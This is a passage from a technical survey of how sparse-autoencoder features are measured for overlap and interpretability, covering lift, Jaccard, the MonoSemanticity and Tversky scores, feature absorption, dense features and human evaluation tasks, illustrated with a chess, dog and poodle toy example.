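| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.586 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
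| (4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 1.15 | 0.926 |

The last row shows why the strength-weighted measures are useful. Three tiny values raise the count from 1 to 4 but hardly change the other two columns.

Adding zeros to a list raises its Hoyer measure but doesn't change its participation ratio. If a list has two equal values and the rest are zero, going from 4 entries to 100 raises the Hoyer measure from 0.586 to 0.954, while the participation ratio stays at 2. The participation ratio is therefore better for measuring how many places a feature uses, and the Hoyer measure is better for measuring how concentrated the feature is within a fixed frame. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, use the Hoyer measure in this way. They apply it to heatmaps of where a feature fires in an image, average it over the feature's nine most activating images, and find that it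 tracks human scores across six vision models.

An effective number can also describe a whole dictionary. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adds up each feature's activity over a dataset and computes the entropy of the features' shares of the total. The effective number is how many equally active features would give the same entropy. In the example, the totals are 4, 2 and 5, so the effective number is 2.8 out of 3.

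Researchers also use firing rates to choose which features to study. Colin and colleagues exclude features that fire on more than 10% of patches. Chiaburu and colleagues exclude features with too few active patches, then keep the 200 with the highest average strength. Both sets of results therefore describe only part of the dictionary.

### Neuron overlap

The participation ratio of the weights in a feature's direction gives the effective number of neurons that carry the feature. Chess, at (1, 0), uses one neuron, and dog, at (0.6, 0.8), uses 1.4²/1 = 1.96. Some researchers square the weights before applying the formula, which would give 1.85 for dog, so a reported figure needs to include the formula used.

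A feature's neuron support is the $k$ neurons with the largest weights, where $k$ is the feature's participation ratio rounded to a whole number. The neuron overlap of two features is the number of neurons in both supports divided by the number in at least one. Chess uses the first neuron and dog uses both, so their neuron overlap is 0.5. Poodle and dog also have an overlap of 0.5, and chess and poodle have an overlap of 0.

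To avoid rounding, we can divide each neuron's absolute weight by the feature's total absolute weight, which gives the neuron's share of that feature. The overlap between two features is the sum, over all neurons, of the smaller of their two shares. The shares are (1, 0) for chess and (0.43, 0.57) for dog, so their overlap is 0.43. The overlap between poodle and dog is 0.57.

Either version changes when the axes rotate. The 45-degree rotation described earlier raises the neuron overlap of chess and poodle from 0 to 1. In large layers, nearly orthogonal directions can have high neuron overlap without a specially chosen rotation. A random direction in a layer of 2,000 neurons has a participation ratio of about 1,270. Two random directions therefore have a neuron overlap of about 0.47, although their cosine is typically around 0.02. A neuron overlap of 0.4 would be below chance in such a layer.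 The measure is meaningful only in layers whose axes are not arbitrary.

### Jaccard, containment and lift

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of inputs on which two features fire, out of $N$ inputs in total. Three measures describe how far the sets overlap:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad \text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{N\,|A \cap B|}{|A|\,|B|}$$

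Lift is the observed number of shared inputs divided by the number expected if the features fired independently. Chess fires on four of the ten texts and dog on five, so the expected number of shared texts is 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. They share one, so their lift is 0.5.

| Measure | Chess and poodle | Chess and dog | Poodle and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Containment of the rarer feature | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/2 = 1 |
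| Lift | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cosine, for comparison | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Jaccard overlap is the measure to use for finding duplicates, because it is close to 1 only when two features fire on nearly the same inputs. It is a poor guide to whether one feature is a special case of another. If a breed feature fires on 10 texts, all among the 1,000 on which a dog feature fires, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.01. Containment shows this relation, since it is 1 for the breed feature in the dog feature and 0.01 in the other direction. Containment is misleading when the larger feature fires on almost every input, because such a feature contains nearly every other feature.

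Lift shows whether one feature is evidence for the other. Its maximum is 1 divided by the larger firing rate, so no feature can have a lift above 2 with dog, which fires on half the texts. For rare features, lift can be very large even when there is little evidence of a relationship. Two features that each fire once in a million inputs, on the same input, have a lift of a million based on that single input. This matters in practice because two features that each fire on 0.15% of inputs would fire together by chance only about twice in a million inputs.

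The choice of dataset also affects lift. Adding ten texts that mention neither chess nor dogs raises the lift of chess and dog from 0.5 to 1, and that of poodle and dog from 2 to 4, while the Jaccard and containment values stay the same. Whether two features fire together less often than chance therefore depends on the dataset. Differences in text length cause a related error, because long texts activate more features, which raises the lift of most pairs. *Beyond Token Scale* controls for length when it tests whether a feature that fires in one passage also fires in the next. It uses passages of matching length, shuffled across documents, as a baseline and reports the difference from that baseline instead of the ratio.

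Jaccard overlap also needs a baseline. Two independent features have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.33 if each fires on half the inputs, but 0.005 if each fires on 1%. Shared firing across the whole dictionary similarly depends on L0. An input with 100 active features contains 4,950 pairs that fire together, and an input with 50 contains 1,225. Halving L0 therefore cuts average shared firing to about a quarter, whatever the features represent, so a fall in shared firing that comes with a fall in L0 is not separate evidence of a better dictionary.

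Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that ever fire together, regardless of how often. In the example it is 2/3. Chiaburu and colleagues measured it on whole images for 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, and obtained 1.0000 in 23 of them. They read this as a first sign that the features are still polysemantic. A simpler explanation is that the measure is saturated. Two unrelated features that each fire on 5% of 5,000 images will probably fire together on about a dozen of them, and a single shared image is enough for the pair to count as connected.

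### Why close directions may rarely fire together

Chess and dog have a cosine of 0.6 but fire together half as often as chance would predict. This makes sense for a network that is short of dimensions. A threshold can remove the false dog reading when only chess is active, but no fixed threshold can correct the 0.6 that each feature adds to the other's reading when both are active. Interference is therefore most harmful between features that often fire together, so if some unrelated features have to share a direction, it is best if they rarely fire together, as with the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' networks.

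Poodle and dog have related meanings and close directions, and they fire together twice as often as chance would predict. High directional overlap can thus occur with either high or low lift, so the two measures are more informative together than alone. When cosine is high, a lift below 1 suggests a shortage of space, while a high lift suggests related features or duplicates, which containment and Jaccard overlap help to tell apart.

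*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares features across two SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 entries. Each pair consisted of one feature from each SAE. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two features fired. This may be because a close match across dictionaries often means that both SAEs learned the same feature. Two features within one dictionary need not fire together just because their directions are close. For example, the Pythia features for "the" and for possessives have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but a Jaccard overlap of only 0.02.

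### Comparing only the strongest inputs

Some researchers compare only the inputs that activate each feature most, instead of its full support. Pach and colleagues took the 16 most activating images for each of 12,278 features and calculated the Jaccard overlap for all 75 million pairs of features. About 16,000 pairs shared at least one image, and only 20 had an overlap above 0.5. They conclude that the features represent highly distinct concepts.

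The baseline weakens this conclusion. The images came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million. If each feature's 16 images were chosen at random, about 15,000 pairs would share at least one, so the observed overlap is close to the least one could expect. But the test could hardly have found more even if many features were redundant. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so two features that detect the same dog breed, and whose top 16 images are effectively random picks from that class, would share no image about 82% of the time. The 20 pairs above 0.5 are probably real duplicates, but determining whether the other pairs are distinct would require their full supports.

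### The MonoSemanticity Score

The measures so far compare the supports of two features. The MonoSemanticity Score (MS), which Pach and colleagues introduced, describes a single feature by how similar the images in its support are. A separate image model, the encoder, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$. With $a_n$ as the feature's strength on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is a weighted average over pairs of different images:

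$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula in their paper instead divides by the total number of image pairs. They cannot have obtained their results this way, because those results reach 1.00 for features that fire on few images. For example, a feature that fires at full strength on only two images out of ten, and those two are identical, scores 1 with the weighted average and 0.02 with the printed formula.

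Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula and obtained averages between 0.0004 and 0.106. With that formula, a feature that fires on 1% of images cannot score above about 0.0001, however alike those images are. This fits their results, where the SAE with the most active features had the highest score and the one with the fewest had the lowest in all nine combinations of vision model and dataset. Their finding that MS does not correlate with an automated interpretability score is therefore weak evidence about the weighted average.

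The weighted version also has a baseline problem, because some encoders give images higher similarity scores in general. When Pach and colleagues scored the original neurons of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the average was 0.01 with one encoder and 0.48 with another. An MS value should therefore be compared with the value for a feature that fires equally on all images.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes that comparison for SAEs trained on two models of satellite data. It also includes SAEs whose decoders kept their initial directions. After subtracting the score for uniform firing, these SAEs reached 83–87% of the trained SAEs' score for one model and 64–66% for the other. An SAE can therefore get much of a good MS by firing on few inputs, without learning feature directions.

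Pach and colleagues validated MS against human judgments. They showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs from 71 participants, and the majority answer matched MS 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1 to over 93% when they differed by more than 0.8.

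The 79% depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, since they spread the score differences across the whole range. In the two CLIP SAEs they drew on, the average feature score was about 0.2, with a standard deviation just under 0.2. Two features picked at random would therefore usually have similar scores, and for such pairs, agreement was between 56% and about 70%. Participants also judged only the similarity of images, which is what MS calculates. They were not asked to say what a feature represents or predict where it fires.

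Because MS is an average, it cannot distinguish a feature that fires on two tight groups, such as poodles and chessboards, from one that fires on loosely similar images. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) look for such groups by clustering a neuron's 50 most activating patches. They score how separate the clusters are, how well they match class labels and how easily each can be named, then compare each score with a chance level and multiply the three results. As described, the chance level for separation is flawed because it comes from rotating all the patch vectors together. This leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the rotated patches are exactly as clustered as the originals.

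### The Tversky Monosemanticity Score

Filus and Pokuciński proposed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) in July 2026 to avoid the dependence on an encoder. It judges inputs to be similar if they activate the same features of the SAE. For two inputs with sets of active features $B_n$ and $B_m$, it uses an index from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity:

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

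Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which makes the index the Jaccard overlap of the two sets. A feature's TMS is the average index over all pairs of inputs on which it fires. In the example, chess fires alone on texts 1 to 3 and with dog on text 4. Three of the six pairs have an index of 1 and the other three have an index of 1/2, so chess scores 0.75. Poodle scores 1 because the two texts on which it fires have identical active features. Dog scores 0.57 because it fires sometimes with chess, sometimes with poodle and sometimes alone.

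TMS treats shared firing as evidence that a feature is interpretable, provided the feature consistently fires with the same others. This is because a feature for bird wings will tend to fire alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature will fire alongside different features each time. Treating low support overlap as a sign of interpretability would often rank the same features in the opposite order.

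The example also shows that the score doesn't always match how easy a feature is to understand. Dog scores lowest because it is general and appears in varied contexts, but a reader would easily understand it. Redundancy can also raise the score. Adding an exact copy of the chess feature raises chess from 0.75 to 0.83 without making it any clearer. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the inputs in a feature's support vary, to guard against meaningless shared firing.

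They compared TMS with MS, feature by feature, in 54 SAEs trained on three vision models:

| Model | Range of rank correlations between TMS and MS |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 (images only) | 0.50 to 0.93, above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs |
| BLIP2 (images and text) | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| CLIP (images and text) | 0.22 to 0.90 |

Each model also supplied the image vectors used to compute MS for its own SAEs. MS and TMS agreed best for DINOv3, whose vectors for different images are the least alike, with an average cosine of 0.07 compared with 0.52 for CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to distortion in MS, but the correlations are equally consistent with TMS being the less accurate measure.

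Filus and Pokuciński also removed the SAE features most important for recognising a class of images and measured the loss of accuracy. When they removed one feature, accuracy fell more for SAEs with a higher average TMS, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 across the three models. The correlations for MS were similar, at 0.72 to 0.88. The SAEs differed in how many features they allowed to be active, and stricter limits tended to produce both higher TMS and larger losses, so sparsity may explain part of the relation. The experiment concerns editing, and Filus and Pokuciński did not compare TMS with human judgments. TMS is linked to those judgments only through its correlation with MS, which participants had confirmed as a measure of how alike images look.

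## Cases where low overlap and easy understanding come apart

Trained networks contain unclear features that barely overlap and clear features that overlap a great deal, and both kinds are easy to construct. Low overlap is therefore not a reliable sign that features are easy to understand. Defenders of the assumption have a reasonable reply in most cases, but their replies narrow the original claim.

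### Rotating the dictionary

Consider only chess and poodle, whose directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. Now describe the same two neurons with a dictionary whose entries are turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The features stay where they are, and only the dictionary has moved. Rebuilding each kind of text takes these strengths:

| Text contains | Matching dictionary | Rotated dictionary |
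|---|---|---|
| chess only | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| poodle only | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| both | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |

The rotated entries are still perpendicular, so their directional overlap is zero. But the first is equally strong on a chess text and a poodle text, so a reader would have to call it "chess or poodles". Rotating a perpendicular pair by any angle within its plane gives another perpendicular pair, so measuring directional overlap can't identify the pair that matches the features. Zero overlap is therefore not enough to make a feature easy to understand.

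The usual reply is that SAE training also penalises the strengths, which rules most rotations out. On a text with only one of the two features, the rotated strengths add up to 1.41 in absolute value, compared with 1 for the matching dictionary. On a text with both, however, they still add up to 1.41, compared with 2. If $J$ is the Jaccard overlap of the two features, the matching dictionary costs $1 + J$ on average over the texts that contain at least one of them. The rotated dictionary is cheaper once $J$ exceeds 0.41. (An SAE does not allow negative strengths, so it would need a third entry pointing opposite to the second, but the total cost would be the same.)

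A sparsity penalty protects well against rotation when features are independent and fire rarely. Their Jaccard overlap is then close to zero, so the penalty strongly favours the dictionary that matches them. The penalty may encourage rotation when the overlap exceeds 0.41, but independent features overlap that much only if each fires on more than about 59% of inputs.

### Absorption

Absorption lowers support overlap but also makes a feature harder to understand. Suppose the dog feature stops firing on the two poodle texts, and the poodle feature's direction changes to include the dog direction. The dictionary still reconstructs every text exactly as before.

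| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which dog fires | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 7, 8 |
| Texts on which poodle fires | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Jaccard overlap of the two | 0.4 | 0 |
| Active features per text | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Decoder direction of poodle | (0, 1) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| Decoder cosine of the two | 0.8 | 0.949 |

The dictionary has improved by Jaccard overlap and by the number of active features, but it has got worse by decoder cosine because both entries now contain the dog direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average nearest-neighbour cosine as a sign that several features represent the same information, so by that standard the dictionary would be worse.

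The first feature is also harder for a reader to understand, because its accurate description is now "dog, except poodles", which is longer and seems arbitrary. The reader may miss the exception, since texts 4, 7 and 8 are all about dogs and suggest the label "dog", and would then wrongly expect the feature to fire on texts 5 and 6.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption* and showed why sparsity training rewards it. Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general feature and $f_2$ the direction of a specific feature that occurs only when the general one does. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder directions are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the decoder directions are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$.

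When only the general feature is present, the two entries have strengths 1 and 0, and the decoder returns $f_1$. When both are present, the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the strengths add up to $2 - \delta$. Full absorption therefore halves the sparsity penalty on these inputs.

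In the proof, the second decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which would shrink the strengths even without absorption. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length at 1. The conclusion still holds for them, because the strengths then add up to $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. For dog and poodle, whose directions are already close, the sum falls only from 2 to 1.90. A limit on the number of active features gives a stronger incentive for absorption, because full absorption always cuts two active features to one.

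Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature fired only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as expected from the proof. Partial absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general entry still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Jaccard overlap would not reveal this, because the entry fires on nearly the same inputs.

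### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, a property with an undisputed answer. They trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict the letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then compared the probe with features from public SAEs on that model.

One feature in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81. Yet it doesn't fire on "short", where a different feature, one for variants of that word, fires instead. The second feature's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

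Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the component along the probe direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a feature that any reader would label "short".

To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fires. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some on Llama and Qwen models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate is probably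 an underestimate, since it excludes partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed content.

Changing the sparsity did not produce a reliable detector either, and none of the SAEs matched the probe. At a low L0, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at a high L0 they found more words but made more false detections.

Harmless feature splitting can produce the same low support overlap. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into a feature for capital L and a feature for lowercase l. Their supports are disjoint, as are those of "short" and "starts with S, except short". Chanin and colleagues do not consider such splitting necessarily a problem, because both features are still easy to identify. Jaccard overlap is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell a useful distinction from an arbitrary gap.

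Later work uses absorption as a routine quality score. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, measures each feature's contribution to the probe without switching features off. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this makes the score more consistent across layers. The original method stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

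*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) equates a lower absorption score with better interpretability, and reports that SAEs with a low L0 have high absorption scores. A low L0 also reduces shared firing, so if shared firing and absorption are both signs of poor interpretability, lowering L0 improves one and worsens the other. Neither score involves human readers. The absorption score measures how reliably a feature detects a labelled concept. It is sensible to infer that gaps in detection mislead people, but the score doesn't test this.

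Absorption is a problem for support overlap, and decoder cosine only partly avoids it. The cosine does rise, but only someone who knows its earlier value can see that. A cosine of 0.949 between poodle and dog might also mean that the network gives the two concepts nearly the same direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between encoder and decoder instead. In their proof, full absorption gives the two decoder directions a cosine of 0.71 and the two encoder directions a cosine of −0.71. They warn that such a mismatch may have other causes. Poodle and dog show a similar one before any absorption because their decoder directions are close.

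### Overlap that carries information

Clear features can also overlap a great deal. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, because January, for example, appears in passages with February and December more often than with August. No two months are perpendicular, yet a linear readout accounted for 98% of the variation in which months a passage mentions. "January" is a very easy feature to understand, and its closeness to "February" reflects how often the two months appear together in the text. Making the twelve directions perpendicular would leave each month as clear as before but remove the information about their order.

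The network depends on the overlap to reconstruct rarer words. When Prieto and colleagues gave it "Beatles" alone, it could hardly reconstruct the word. It did much better on real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames also occur. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative offset and a cut-off at zero kept the network from producing "Beatles" for similar passages without the word. Someone who wanted to know how this network represents the band would have to look at the overlapping features together.

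Features can also have similar directions without tending to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which compass direction one US city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned a map of the cities, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had never seen, accounting for 98% of the variation. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and removed everything else, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%. Nearby cities overlap because they have similar coordinates, which the network uses to compute its answer. The simplest description of the network is therefore in terms of coordinates, and treating each city as a separate feature that shouldn't overlap with others would miss it.

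Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about a language model with a thousand features for animals, all lying in a fifty-dimensional space. The fifty axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some parts of the model use the animal directions, for instance to retrieve a fact about elephants. Others use the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room may trouble someone with an allergy.

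There are two obvious dictionaries for this space:

| | Fifty attributes | Thousand animals |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square cosine between entries | 0 | at least 0.138 |
| Active entries when the text mentions one animal | about 50 | 1 |
| Connections needed to explain a fact about elephants | about 50 | 1 |
| Connections needed to explain a use of size | 1 | about 1,000 |

The attribute dictionary has less directional overlap, but the animal dictionary has fewer active features. Neither measure determines which dictionary is easier to understand, because that depends on which part of the model a person wants to explain. Combining the dictionaries does not help. Each already accounts for the whole activation, so a combined dictionary would have to split the activation between them, say in half. A part of the model that uses only "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the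 elephant entry and half from the fifty attributes.

Critics of the example object that a model which represents an elephant only as a bundle of attributes has no separate representation of an elephant. They argue that the attributes are the true features because they can vary freely, so a good dictionary should contain the attributes and leave out the animals. Low overlap would then once again go with correctness. The reply is that parts of the model respond specifically to the elephant combination, and a list of fifty attributes hides this just as a list of neurons hides features. That reply seems right for anyone who wants to explain those parts. But the model is imaginary, and we don't know how often real networks work this way. The city network shows only that a network can represent things by their attributes, not that it responds to specific combinations, since its task doesn't require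 it to recognise a particular city.

### Features that fire on much of the text

A feature that fires on half of all inputs will also fire on about half of the inputs that activate any feature independent of it. Very common properties therefore unavoidably have high support overlap, even when they are easy to understand. SAE researchers call features that fire this often "dense", and many have suspected that they are side effects of training.

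Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed the space spanned by one SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by the same number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Dense features therefore come from something in the model's activations.

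Several kinds of dense features have roles simple enough to state in one sentence. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. In the last layers, others raise or lower the probability that the next token begins with a certain letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. In early layers, some roughly separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".

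Most of the SAE features that fired on over 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, in both the encoder and the decoder. Each pair seems to represent the two ends of one line, which a single feature cannot do because its activation is never negative. Overlap measures that ignore the sign of the cosine similarity therefore overstate how redundant these dense features are.

Other dense features are much harder to interpret. The two features in one pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened each member of such pairs while the model was writing, and used a language model to judge which member's typical texts the output resembled. The judgment was unclear in about 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from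 other texts. These features may mark whichever topic is current, so that their meaning changes from text to text. Another group of dense features seems to regulate how confident the model's predictions are, and looking at the tokens on which they fire reveals almost nothing about that role.

The evidence shows that a feature can fire on many inputs and still have a clear role, but not that dense features are as easy to understand as sparse ones. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. It is still fair to treat a high firing rate as a warning sign with known exceptions.

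They also raise the rotation problem. Dense features are active together so often that an SAE could reconstruct the activations equally well from combinations of the true features. The SAE may then have found the space these features span but not their individual directions, so the roles assigned to single features would partly depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Separating lack of space from related meaning

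The months and the dense features suggest a narrower version of the assumption. Overlap might harm understanding when unrelated features, such as chess and dog, share a direction for lack of space, but it might be harmless or useful between related features, such as poodle and dog.

But the two causes are not fully separate, because related features also move closer together when dimensions are scarce. The degree of scarcity needed for this varies between groups of words. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order. It is more precise to ask whether the interference makes a feature easier or harder to read.

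In a word network, researchers know every true feature and can present each one alone. This let Prieto and colleagues check whether close directions belong to words that occur together, whether a word is easier to reconstruct in context than alone, and whether a linear readout can recover it. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a non-linear step that filters out interference. Researchers have no such list of true features for a language model, and Prieto and colleagues leave separating these cases in more complex, real-world settings to future research.

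The only test left for a real network is the earlier comparison of cosine with lift, but it fails after absorption. Poodle and dog then have a cosine of 0.949 and a lift of 0, which looks like two unrelated concepts forced together. The comparison would also fail for nearby cities, whose features are close because the cities share a property, not because they occur together.

With labels from outside the network, a researcher can test whether overlap between two particular features reflects a known relation. A first-letter probe, for example, exposes absorption because everyone agrees on how a word is spelt. *HiPACE* (2026) uses families of related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and compares them with randomly assembled groups to check that an effect depends on a real hierarchy. It studies dictionaries that keep a shared direction for fruit instead of separate ones for apple,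 banana and pear, which is close to the reverse of the "short" case. Most pairs in a large dictionary have no labels, so a researcher can't tell from a high cosine alone whether the network lacked room to separate the two features or learned a connection that nobody has named.

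## Measuring whether people understand a feature

Only a test with people can show that someone understands a feature, because a cosine similarity or a probe measures how closely the feature resembles a known concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell the examples that activate it from those that do not. Researchers have based several tasks on this idea. Participants can partly succeed at each task without understanding the feature, so the scores need as much scrutiny as overlap figures.

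### Finding the intruder

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion task in 2009 for research on topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes. A participant sees several words from one topic and one from elsewhere, such as "poodle, kennel, bishop, leash, terrier", and picks the one that doesn't belong. If the topic's words have nothing in common, participants can only guess. Other researchers later used the task on word vectors.

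Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to SAE features by replacing words with short texts. Each trial has four texts on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens highlighted, and one intruder on which it doesn't, with random tokens highlighted. The four texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so that a trial doesn't mix strong examples with weak ones.

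The researchers took the test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Tasks with different chance levels are easier to compare after a correction for guessing. If a participant knows the answer on a share $k$ of trials and guesses on the rest, then

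$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of pure guessing. An accuracy of 65% with a chance level of 20% gives a $k$ of 56%.

The scores for single features are rough because each feature had about 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The highlighting may also help participants, because a highlight on an arbitrary word such as "of" can make the intruder look odd regardless of what the other texts have in common.

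Accuracy rose to 78% on the strongest examples, so tests that show only those make a feature look clearer than it is over its whole range. Paulo and Belrose also tried intruders that activate the same feature at a different strength, with the language model Llama 3.1 70B as the participant. It picked out one of the weakest examples from among the strongest 51% of the time, but picked out a strong example from among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. If most features had one meaning and were simply on or off, it should have scored near the chance rate of 20% in both cases.

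### Choosing between two images

In vision research, the usual task is a forced choice. A participant sees images that strongly activate a neuron or feature and images that barely activate it, then decides which of two new images also activates it strongly. Chance accuracy is 50%. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) used this task to compare ways of explaining a feature. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images generated to activate the feature, and more often after seeing natural images.

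In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann and two colleagues extended the task to nine vision models. Each trial had nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images. The study covered 767 neurons and similar units, with about 30 participants for each, and cost at least $12,000.

Participants can answer the forced choice correctly without knowing what the feature represents, by working out what it is *not* about. If the weakly activating images all show corn, and one of the two new images shows corn too, the other is the obvious answer.

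Colin and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps. They reran the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the feature's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants could learn little about the feature from these images, so those who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
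| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the original study | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the uninformative baseline | 23 | 27 |

Both models beat chance, ResNet-50 by a larger margin. ResNet-50 looked more interpretable in the original study, but subtracting each model's baseline reverses the ranking.

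The reversal depends on how the baseline is corrected for. ResNet-50's higher baseline leaves it less room to score above that baseline. Putting each baseline into the formula for $k$ gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. With either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand. Comparisons between dictionaries need the same caution, because a dictionary whose weakly activating images are more recognisable will score higher even if its features are no clearer.

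### Pointing to where a feature fires

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out wrong answers. In both, participants study a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine natural images that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it activates in those images. In the pointing task, they then click on the spot in a new image where they expect the feature to activate.

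The score compares the click with a heatmap for the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let $q$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{q} & \text{if } p < q \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-q}{1-q} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. If the mean is higher than 70% of the pixel values, a click on a pixel with a value higher than 85% of them scores 0.75.

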